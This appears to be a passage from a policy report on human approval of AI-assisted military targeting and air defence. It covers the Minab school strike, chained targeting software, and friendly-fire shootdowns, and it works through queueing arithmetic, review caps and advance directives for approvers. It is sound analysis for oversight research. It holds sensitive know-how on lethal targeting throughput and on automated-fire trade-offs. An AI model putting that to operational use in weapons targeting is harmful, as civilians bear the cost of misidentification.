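The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that targeting platforms can already flag old data and prompt staff to obtain newer images, which would have clearly identified the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

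The 2015 US rules for estimating civilian harm already called for this kind of check, including a warning to the commander if there was no recent imagery. If the 2024 edition kept that step, somebody either skipped it or looked at a current picture of the school and didn't recognize it. A longer review would help much more with a skipped check than with a misread picture.

At 40 seconds each, one person could have compared 1,000 targets with current images in about 11 hours. For planned targets, they could have finished before the war began. The check would not have caught every error, and some mismatches would have taken days to resolve, but one approver's limited time is a weak reason for skipping it.

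There may have been one more chance to stop the attack once it had begun. Just Security reports that missiles hit the compound three times, and that after the first hit the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents. The second missile hit that room. Someone watching live video might have seen children in the yard. But a force attacking 1,000 targets in a day is unlikely to have a person watching each one, and it isn't clear that anyone could still have stopped the second missile.

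### One program's output becomes the next one's input

In Minab, a wrong entry in a database apparently became a recommended target. The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project made with Airwars, illustrates how militaries use AI throughout the process leading to a strike. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, describes a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. People then tend to accept the result without corroborating it.

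Suppose a target passes through five programs, each right 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all five will be right in only 77 percent of cases. In practice, a later program or a person may catch an earlier mistake, which would improve the result. But several programs may also repeat the same error because they rely on the same wrong record, a risk this calculation leaves out.

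This matters for the final approver because AI tools now help with more than detection. RUSI says they are also used to combine intelligence, match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage and assess the results of a strike. An approver may therefore see a target label, a recommended weapon and a reassuring damage estimate, and count them as three pieces of evidence when all three depend on one old entry. If the assessment after the strike uses the same entry, it may wrongly report that the missile destroyed a military building.

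### A strike that may or may not have used AI

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to find targets for the strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a condolence letter.

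When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to this strike, a Central Command spokesperson said there was no indication of its use at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. The second statement weakens the first, because if the military cannot tell whether a strike used AI, finding no sign of AI is little evidence that none was used.

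Airwars says Al-Rawi's death appears to be the first civilian death from an AI-assisted strike that a military has acknowledged, though others often leave out that qualification. The case is better evidence about record-keeping than about Maven's accuracy, because even if software did pick out the car, it may have done so correctly, and the failure may have been in not seeing a man nearby.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that the assessments have not examined the technology used to select targets. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law quoted in Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*, says a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. The military also needs a record of AI use to compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without it.

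### What happened to the other 75 seconds?

The officer who went from 30 targets an hour to 80 cut the time spent on each from 120 seconds to 45. On a favourable reading, the 75 seconds saved had been spent opening files, copying coordinates and waiting for other systems, and the officer had never spent more than 45 seconds judging a target. Drew Cukor's estimate that assembling data took 97 percent of the effort supports this reading, but it can't apply literally to one sign-off, because at 30 targets an hour it would have left the officer under four seconds to judge each one.

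Removing clerical work can also remove mistakes. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Someone could enter the wrong coordinates at each transfer. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps also kept checking the software. Probasco recounts that they noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

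The less favourable reading is that people caught errors during some of the time that was lost. An analyst who has to fetch a photograph from one system and a target record from another may notice that they disagree. The analyst wasn't assigned to look for a fence in the photograph, so a study of the workflow would probably class the whole task as clerical. Once software puts the label and the recommendation on one screen, the analyst has less reason to open the photograph.

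Manson takes roughly this view. According to GZERO Media, she says the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Bloomberg's account of Minab also supports it, because work on proposed target lists took minutes instead of hours and some staff trusted the result too much. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The time saved on one target then goes to the next target rather than to more careful checking.

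However, slower methods also had a poor record. The Kabul team followed the wrong car for eight hours. The entry for the Minab school went uncorrected for about a decade, and for most of that time nobody was under pressure to keep up with fast software. Someone who holds the less favourable reading could answer that nobody had much reason to examine the entry until an attack was near, and by then the process had become fast.

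The favourable reading is more convincing for launchers, which can be recognised by their shape. A building can change from a barracks to a school while its outline from above stays almost the same, and for buildings the evidence from Minab, though incomplete, favours the other reading.

### Data that would settle it

Records of the targets that staff rejected before Maven may be the most useful evidence, if the military kept them. Researchers could use them to find out who rejected each target and what that person was doing at the time. If most rejections came at a formal review, speeding up data collection probably did little harm. If many came from analysts who noticed something odd while gathering the data, the software removed a safeguard that had not been recognized.

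Approval logs for current operations should include the age of any image the approver opened. They should also record the time spent finding material separately from the time spent looking at it, whereas the officer's two hourly rates combine them. The Cipher Brief also recommends regularly auditing how often people overrule the software and treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning.

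An exercise could test the two readings more directly. Two similar groups would review the same old cases, one assembling the evidence by hand and the other using Maven. A few cases would contain outdated records, such as a school still listed as a barracks. If both groups refused the same share of these bad cases, the time Maven saves is mostly time spent on clerical work. The 18th Airborne Corps has had opportunities to run such a test, because it has been developing Maven in 90-day cycles timed to its regular exercises.

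Comparing real strikes would take far more cases. To distinguish a 1 percent misidentification rate from a 2 percent rate with reasonable confidence, investigators would need about 2,300 strikes planned with the software and as many planned without it, with similar targets in both groups. They would have to choose the strikes at random rather than rely on complaints, which come mainly from places where survivors can speak to journalists. The first month in Iran had more than enough strikes for one of the groups, if someone recorded which of them had used Maven.

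## What can a person decide when only seconds are available?

If a missile will arrive in one minute, a person has less than a minute to review a machine's proposal to shoot it down. Air defence crews have faced this problem for decades, so they have the longest record of approving such proposals quickly, but they have also shot down airliners and their own side's jets.

### From radar contact to launch

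A radar detects an object, and software joins successive detections into a "track" with a position, speed and heading. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, describes the next steps. The system compares the track with known flight paths and with the zones where it may fire. Some systems also send an identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) query. The crew or the software then judges whether the object is a threat. If there are several threats, software ranks them.

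In manual mode, a person must approve the launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. The crew of a Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can also abort an interceptor in flight (Hawley, 2017). Hawley's *Patriot Wars* is an Army psychologist's account of more than 35 years' work with such systems.

Several short-range systems can go from detection to engagement in about six seconds in automatic mode, Bode and Watts report. That is how fast the machine can work. The time left for a person also depends on the object's speed and distance:

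time for the person = time until the last useful intercept − interceptor's flight time − time for software and launcher

Suppose a radar detects an object 24 kilometres away and the defenders want to hit it at least 6 kilometres out. The software and launcher need 10 seconds, and an interceptor flying at 900 metres per second needs about 7. (All these figures are assumptions.)

| Object | Speed | Time to fly the 18 km | Left for the person |
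|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 360 seconds | 343 seconds |
| Cruise missile | 300 m/s | 60 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Very fast missile | 900 m/s | 20 seconds | 3 seconds |

One person has almost six minutes to decide whether to attack a lone drone. If thirty drones arrive together, that person has about 11 seconds for each. More approvers would increase the time available for each drone, but not for the very fast missile. Detecting the missile farther away would give a person more time to assess it.

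### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The plane appeared on their radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. Bode and Watts report that Pentagon investigators called this an extremely short decision window, though four minutes is twice as long as the two-minute review.

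During those minutes, the captain's crew told him that the aircraft was descending, while the ship's Aegis combat system correctly displayed it as climbing. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, which may explain the report of a descending aircraft. A senior officer could have caught the error by checking the display, but did not.

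The crew also expected an attack. Fourteen months earlier, missiles from an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the US frigate Stark, whose captain had watched the jet for an hour and did not fire. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first. The airliner did not answer the Vincennes' radio warnings, and the crew took its silence as a sign of hostility, although the pilot was probably not monitoring those channels.

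Another US ship nearby, the Sides, had the same radar data. Its captain decided the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter and did not shoot. The Sides' specialists recognized the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. If the Vincennes had waited another minute and the two crews had talked, the passengers might have survived.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

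In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from a US policy group, gives the time from detection to impact as less than ten seconds. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry deserves more weight because its members investigated this incident.

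The inquiry also found that the Patriot's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order authorized an attack, and the first available launcher fired, killing a US Navy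 F-18 pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley seems right about the training, but someone should have told the director what the order would do in automatic mode.

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that campaign, and two were friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks. The Army had not told the crews, whose training consisted largely of routine drills. Ding (2024) argues that in both the Vincennes and Patriot cases, procurement officials and contractors had increased the risk of an accident by how they chose to develop the software, though he does not deny that the operators also made mistakes.

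### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Hours later, an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had been warned several times that cruise missiles were coming and had mistaken the airliner for one.

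According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to ask a superior for authorization but couldn't get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The account comes from the force that fired the missiles, so it may exaggerate the difficulty of the operator's position. The aircraft's speed, height and position in a civilian air corridor all indicated an airliner.

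Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software should not have confused them. If so, a person misclassified the airliner. The operator also fired without receiving the authorization he had requested. Requiring authorization provides little protection if a crew can still launch when nobody answers.

### The USS Gettysburg

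Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jet for another cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser then fired at a second jet, about a minute behind the first, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

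Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors with only seconds to decide. But the Navy's investigation, described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found plenty of other causes:

- The ship's IFF equipment, which should have identified the jets as friendly, was faulty, and the sailors on watch didn't know.
- The data link that shares aircraft positions between ships had failed repeatedly in the preceding hours and days.
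- The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had taken no part in planning that night's flights.
- Some of the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy later traced the IFF fault to software on many of its ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

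### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

At least two friendly-fire incidents have occurred in the Iran war. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E jets on the morning of 2 March 2026, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived.

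Later reports suggest that a fighter pilot fired the missiles. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites people familiar with the incident who believe a Kuwaiti F/A-18 hit all three jets while responding to Iranian drones. The US military has not confirmed this. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compares the case with the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, a weak comparison if a pilot chose the targets. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* instead attributes the incident to the lack of a shared picture of the sky, which would mislead both pilots and missile crews.

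On 4 December 2026, another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot ejected safely. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that a full investigation is still under way. The incident can't yet be used as evidence about decision time because the military has not published how long the shooter had.

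### What another minute might have changed

| Case | Time to decide | What the shooters took it for | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | About 4 minutes | Attacking fighter | Wrong report of a descent; recent attack on the Stark |
| British Tornado | About 1 minute | Anti-radiation missile | Broad classification rules; no IFF reply; inexperienced crew |
| US Navy F-18 | Unknown | Ballistic missile | Radar interference; an order with an unintended effect |
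| Ukraine International 752 | About 10 seconds | Cruise missile | No contact with superiors; repeated warnings of attack |
| USS Gettysburg | Unknown | Cruise missile | Faulty IFF; little joint training; missed cease-fire calls |

In four of the five cases, the shooters thought they were facing a missile, so they also thought they had only seconds to decide. The Tor-M1 operator could safely have waited, because the airliner leaving Tehran threatened nobody, but someone who believes a cruise missile is coming has only seconds to find out that it isn't. Delaying the launch would have done no harm in these cases, but the crews had no way of knowing that.

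They might not have used the extra time well. In Tehran, another minute might have let the operator reach a superior or watch the aircraft climb. On the Gettysburg, it might have let someone pass on the calls to cease fire. It would have done little for the tactical director in 2003, who did not realize that the order would launch a missile. The captain of the Stark had an hour and made the opposite mistake by failing to defend his ship.

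Expectation probably matters more than the table suggests. The crews had all heard warnings of an attack or were already fighting, and an operator who expects missiles needs less evidence to call something a missile. This lowers the criterion, c, even if the radar picture is perfect. Time pressure makes this bias worse because the operator has fewer chances to notice contrary evidence.

Operators can also misidentify a target when they are not short of time. In July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Bode and Watts cite experts who think the crew mistook it for a Ukrainian transport plane, which would have posed no immediate threat at cruising height. The crew was apparently operating without the usual command and radar vehicles, and probably had no information about civilian flights.

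### Letting the machine fire at drones

A long delay can also kill people. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US military required Patriot crews to get specific permission from an Air Force authority before firing. In Hawley's words, quoted by Bode and Watts, this requirement "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission first.

Drones are slower but come in large numbers. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini of the US military's counter-drone office expected swarms of hundreds or thousands, according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*. He said Pentagon policy required a person to authorize the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. Under that wording, a commander might be able to approve the defence of a base before any particular drone appears.

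The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, allows a system to select and engage targets under human supervision in time-critical defence, according to The Cipher Brief's description of the 2023 edition. The main examples are defending fixed installations and defending ships, vehicles or other platforms against saturation attacks, which involve more weapons than the defenders can handle one by one. This kind of supervision is management by exception. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone, which needs no approval for each intercept, is the same kind of weapon.

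The Cipher Brief claims that requiring approval can lead to more deaths in a mass attack, but it gives no casualty figures. Suppose 60 drones reach a city's defences within ten minutes, and one person takes 20 seconds to approve each intercept. That person can approve only 30. If interceptors succeed nine times in ten, they destroy 27 drones and 33 get through. Without individual approval, the defenders could fire at all 60, and only six would get through. If one person dies for every ten drones that get through, requiring approval results in nearly three more deaths.

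A second approver would solve the problem in this example. If 600 drones arrived in ten minutes, the city would need 20 approvers, all with good radar pictures and some way to avoid approving the same intercept twice. An army might find 20 people for a capital city, but it is unlikely to find that many for every town and power station.

The argument also depends on whether airliners are flying nearby. If automatic fire destroyed one airliner with 180 people on board, the deaths would equal the lives saved on about 67 such nights. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights when Russia invaded in February 2022, which removes most of this risk there. The airspace over Hormuz in 1988 and Tehran in 2020 was open to airliners. In 2014, the authorities left the airspace over eastern Ukraine open even though more than ten military aircraft had been shot down there in the preceding four weeks.

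### A veto that lasts six seconds

If a force drops individual approval, it usually keeps a veto. Bode and Watts argue that having a few seconds to veto an attack is not meaningful control, because operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it fails, know what is happening around them, and be able to question its decisions. Someone with six seconds can do little of this. They also argue that approval becomes a veto in practice once the machine works faster than the person, and that the operator may then take the blame for design failures.

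Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defence systems use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley complains that a "warm body" at the control station is enough to satisfy it. The terminology is also confusing. Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, describes the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but a person who can only override the machine is on the loop, not in it.

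As a compromise, ARI proposes that at least five seconds pass between the machine's recommendation and the shot in lethal attacks on people or platforms. The figure comes partly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. Drivers could not build even a minimal understanding of the situation in less than about three seconds, and they gained little from having more than about seven. Commanders could waive the delay in urgent cases, and it would not apply to shots at incoming munitions.

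Five seconds is a weak safeguard. A driver can see the road, but an air defence operator may have only a symbol on a screen and no way to tell what produced it. The ten seconds reported from Tehran were not enough, and ARI concedes that five seconds alone would not have solved the problem in the Tornado case.

The exemption for munitions is a bigger problem because it leaves aircraft unprotected when people or software mistake them for missiles. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so a crew following that label could have treated the shot as exempt. The same is true of the F-18, the airliner over Tehran and the jet that the Gettysburg hit.

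A six-second veto gives a person almost no control over the individual shot, as critics say. Requiring consent wouldn't necessarily be better, because an operator can't give considered approval in six seconds either. If people have any control in such a case, they exercise it earlier, by deciding where the system operates, what it may shoot at and when to switch it on. They also need to be able to switch it off quickly, since the Gettysburg fired a second time after hitting a friendly jet.

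### Missiles, drones and people

The Patriot's automatic mode was built on control logic designed for a much simpler job. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything else flies there, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a high risk of error. The Patriot works lower, among airliners and friendly jets, where a track is much easier to misread. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. They used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the apparent success made the Army more confident in it.

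Three features make defence against missiles and drones easier to delegate than attacks on people. A missile has a recognizable speed and path, while a man carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer. The defended area, such as a ship or a base, is usually small and known in advance. Few civilians are in the line of fire if airliners stay away, although wreckage and missed shots still fall on whatever is below.

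The consequences of waiting also differ. An incoming missile will probably hit someone if nobody stops it, whereas a truck that drives off can often be attacked another day. Suppose an attack would kill 37 people, as the one on the USS Stark did, and firing would certainly prevent it. If a wrong shot would kill n people, firing saves lives on average only when the chance that the object is hostile exceeds n / (n + 37).

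| If it isn't hostile, it is | People on board | Fire only if the chance that it is hostile exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| An airliner | 290 | 89% |
| A two-seat jet | 2 | 5% |
| An uncrewed drone | 0 | 0% |

Individual consent adds very little when an object is certainly uncrewed, because a wrong shot wastes only an interceptor and perhaps a friendly drone. If the object may be an airliner, consent is very valuable, provided that the person has time to check. An operator who has wrongly ruled out an airliner will use the wrong row of the table and fire on far too little evidence.

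A single automatic setting for everything in the sky is therefore a poor design. Hawley criticizes the Patriot's automatic mode for being mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence a decision. A better design would let the system fire by itself inside a small zone closed to crewed aircraft, but require an operator's consent to fire at any object in or near an air corridor, even if the software labels it a missile. Defenders would then respond more slowly to a real missile flying along the corridor, so they would have to decide beforehand whether to close the corridor to airliners.

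## Can one person approve more without examining less?

An approver usually has more time to decide on a truck or building than on a missile, so a force that falls behind in approving attacks on ground targets has options besides automatic fire. It can add approvers, prepare their material better, send them fewer proposals, or let one decision cover many attacks. The last option raises the number of attacks per person the most, mainly because the person no longer examines each target.

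### More approvers

A person who spends 70 percent of each hour reviewing can complete 21 two-minute reviews. At that rate, the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would take about 48 people. Keeping 48 people on duty around the clock takes 8,064 hours of work a week, or about 200 people working 40 hours each.

Approvers who take proposals from one shared queue keep them waiting for less time, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. For two approvers the formula is:

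mean wait = ρ² / (μ(1 − ρ²))

Here μ is still one person's rate, 30 an hour, and ρ is the arrival rate divided by 2μ. Each person in the table is busy 90 percent of the time.

| People sharing one queue | Proposals per hour | Mean wait | Share waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 18 minutes | 70% |
| 2 | 54 | 8.5 minutes | 52% |
| 10 | 270 | 1.3 minutes | 5% |

The formula leaves out the time approvers need to understand an unfamiliar area when the next proposal can come from anywhere. If this adds six seconds to each review, two people who share 54 proposals an hour (27 each) lose the whole advantage of sharing. At 21 each, it would take about 20 extra seconds to cancel the advantage. Sharing therefore works best among people who watch the same area.

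A commander with a large shared queue might also be tempted to cut staff. In theory, 36 people could answer 1,000 proposals an hour with an average wait of under half a minute. But they would be busy 93 percent of the time, well above the 70 percent planning threshold.

Finding enough people may be harder than the arithmetic suggests. A one-star general approves drone strikes in the US Air Force's account, and no army has 200 generals to spare. An army would have to delegate the authority to junior officers, like the 22-year-old lieutenant who fired on the British Tornado in 2003. Ukraine would struggle to find even enough junior officers, because its front-line units have 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, and some have 30 percent, according to The Cipher Brief.

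More approvers also means more opinions about how much evidence is enough. If one person rejects an attack on a car and another drone proposes it again, a shared queue may send the new request to someone more lenient.

### Better preparation

The most clerical parts of the two-minute review are reading the proposal, which takes 20 seconds, and confirming the authority and the weapon, which takes 15. If software eliminated both, the review would take 85 seconds and one person could complete 42 an hour instead of 30. Any further gain would require spending less time identifying the target and looking for civilians. Computing the damage estimate beforehand wouldn't save the approver more time, because the two minutes already assume that somebody has done it.

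Software might also safely reduce the time people spend looking, by showing them where to look. Medical laboratories have tried this. In the United States, cytotechnologists, who search Pap smears for abnormal cells, may examine at most 100 slides a day. Regulators set a limit of 200 for the first computer-assisted device when they approved it in 2003, and 170 for a rival product five years later, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. *Informatics applied to cytology* explains that people accept higher counts because the computer leaves less of each slide for a person to examine.

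*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) cites research on staff who had such a system. When their time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides in which they found abnormalities fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent, and the false-negative rate rose from 3.8 to 7.0 percent. The imaging improved sensitivity when staff spent as long looking as before, but CAP Today concludes that faster screening cancels out that gain.

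Trueblood and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 37 students and 19 pathologists judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. Before some images, a red dot indicated that the next cell was probably cancerous, and participants knew the dot was right 65 percent of the time. The dot made both groups more inclined to call a cell cancerous, and the pathologists responded much as the students did. Some shift was reasonable, since the dot carried information. But a software label could similarly influence an approver before they look at the target, and experience may offer little protection.

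The Cipher Brief recommends that software attach reasons and a confidence score to its output, so that people can decide what to examine most closely. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, explains that a score of 95 percent can mislead because it measures only how well the object fits the model. Cardboard wheels made to fool the sensor may score highly, and in fog the software may mistake every vehicle for a truck.

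A score can also mislead without any trickery. Suppose software recognizes 95 percent of military trucks and mislabels 5 percent of civilian trucks as military. If there are equal numbers of each, 95 percent of its "military" labels are right. In a town with 20 civilian trucks for every military one, only 49 percent of those labels are right.

ARI describes a hypothetical naval officer who has time to read a score of 94 percent but not to ask whether the radio signal behind it came from the ship in the picture. A list of reasons for and against might raise that question, but reading a hundred words takes about 25 seconds, which is longer than the review now allows for the entire proposal. Devitt notes that telling commanders about uncertainty can delay their decisions, though training them beforehand to handle it may help. Better evidence may therefore lengthen a careful review. That could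 be well worth the extra time, but it wouldn't let anyone approve more.

Faster preparation can also give people more to review. In DASH 2, a US Air Force battle-management experiment in 2025, software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it, according to the US Department of War. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, DefenseScoop reports. A person who spent two minutes on each of 6,000 options would need 200 hours to review them all.

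The programs ranked their options, so a commander would presumably read only the top few. But only about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were sound, though a fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* attributes the time saved to faster drafting of options, which comes before the decision and now takes tens of seconds instead of minutes or tens of minutes.

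### Fewer proposals

The Cipher Brief proposes limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given period. The Pap smear rules are a fairly detailed model for such a cap. As quoted by Roberson (2012), they set an absolute maximum of 100 slides and forbid laboratories to use that number as a performance target. A supervisor sets each worker's individual limit based on their performance and reassesses it at least every six months.

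New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed lowering the state's maximum from 100 to 80. Its formula counts only the hours that someone actually spends examining slides:

limit = hours spent examining × 80 / 8

Someone who examines slides for six hours could therefore do 60. By the same method, an approver who takes two minutes per proposal could review 30 for each hour spent reviewing, or 168 in an eight-hour shift at 70 percent utilization.

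Unlike slides, many targets can't wait until tomorrow. If 60 proposals arrive in an hour and the cap is 21, 39 lapse without an attack, and some rocket launchers escape. Software would probably choose which 21 reach the approver, who would never see the proposals it ranked too low. An enemy who knew about the cap could use decoys to fill it.

A force that buys better software will also want to raise the limit on how many engagements one person can approve. CAP Today, a pathology magazine, considers the maximum for computer-assisted screening too high for most workers and argues that limits should not be based on extrapolated numbers.

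Removing duplicates is probably the easiest improvement. If ten drones send 30 proposals an hour about 12 different vehicles, and each proposal takes two minutes to review, merging the duplicates cuts the approver's work from 60 minutes to 24. The approver may also see each vehicle from several sides. But if proposals about two different trucks are merged by mistake, the approver could examine one truck while the weapon goes to the one beside it.

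Modern drones may be able to avoid this. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish developer's account of its drone software, reports that combining successive images located targets to within one or two metres. But the drones share detections only when they have a radio link. Two drones cut off from each other could both propose the same truck, or one could propose a truck the approver has already refused.

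Software can also discard weak proposals before anyone sees them. *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides* describes a large cervical screening project in which an AI system classed nearly 70 percent of slides as normal. Cytologists agreed with 98.27 percent of those classifications. The remaining 1.72 percent, roughly 500 slides, had abnormalities, though none of the most serious kind that the researchers were concerned about missing.

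Having software discard proposals is safer for civilians than having it automatically approve the "obvious" cases, because a wrongly discarded proposal lets a target get away, while a wrongly approved one may kill somebody. But discarding reduces the work by less than it reduces the number of proposals, since the easy cases go first. Suppose half of 60 proposals need one minute each and half need three. Discarding the easy half removes 50 percent of the proposals but only 25 percent of the work. And if nearly all the remaining proposals are valid, the approver has more reason to say yes on weak evidence.

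Tiered queues sort proposals by difficulty instead of discarding them. In the earlier example, one approver received 20 proposals an hour, 18 needing one minute and two needing 11, and the average wait was 6.5 minutes. If two approvers with that workload divide it so that one takes all 36 easy cases and the other takes the four hard ones, easy cases wait 45 seconds and hard ones about 15 minutes. Many of the hard targets will leave before anyone examines them, which may be acceptable if they are cars in villages. The benefit depends on accurate sorting, because a program that mistakes a family's car for an easy case sends it to the approver who spends only one minute on it.

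A compulsory minimum review time directly limits how quickly one person can approve attacks. ARI's five-second minimum would allow one person to approve up to 720 an hour. It would permit the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza and the 45-second sign-offs with Maven, and of the rates discussed so far for ground targets, it would rule out only a single commander approving 1,000 an hour. ARI calls five seconds a floor and would let commanders require more where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous.

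A two-minute minimum for each target would change behaviour, but approvers would have to wait even when they had recognized a launcher in ten seconds. The regulators of the first Pap smear device set a better kind of limit. They required anyone examining the maximum of 200 slides to take at least eight hours, an average of 2.4 minutes per slide. Under a similar rule, an approver could decide quickly about a launcher and use the time saved to examine a car.

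### One decision for several targets

Suppose ten trucks travel in a convoy and the software proposes them as a group. If the approver spends two minutes reviewing the whole group rather than each truck, they can authorize 300 attacks an hour instead of 30. But the 40 seconds for identification must now cover ten trucks, which leaves four seconds for each.

The approver could instead identify every truck properly and do the other checks once, as long as the trucks are close enough together to share the same surroundings and the same kind of weapon will hit them. The review then takes 80 seconds plus 40 seconds for each of the ten trucks, or eight minutes. At that rate, one person can authorize 75 attacks an hour, two and a half times as many as before, without skipping a check.

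Without those individual checks, large groups become risky even when the software is accurate. If 2 percent of the trucks it proposes are civilian, a group of 10 contains at least one civilian truck about 18 percent of the time, and a group of 50 does about 64 percent of the time. The law also limits grouping, since Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target.

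A person can approve several attacks one at a time and let software time them to hit simultaneously. According to Auterion (2026), a drone company, one operator commanded three armed drones that destroyed three separate targets at the same time at a US range in Florida. At two minutes each, approving three such attacks in turn would take six minutes.

### Permission in advance

A commander can also authorize attacks before any target appears, by specifying an area, a period and the permitted types of target. Devitt proposes a formal version, the "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

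Commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists would prepare the directive together. They would simulate possible missions, slowing down the fast ones so that people could follow each decision. The directive would set out the permitted missions, the expected terrain and weather, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state who is responsible for what and which records the machine must keep. The commander who signs it would need to know the system thoroughly, while more senior leaders would need a good summary.

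Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, it should have a directive explaining why. Devitt doesn't recommend any particular weapon and leaves open whether such systems behave predictably enough.
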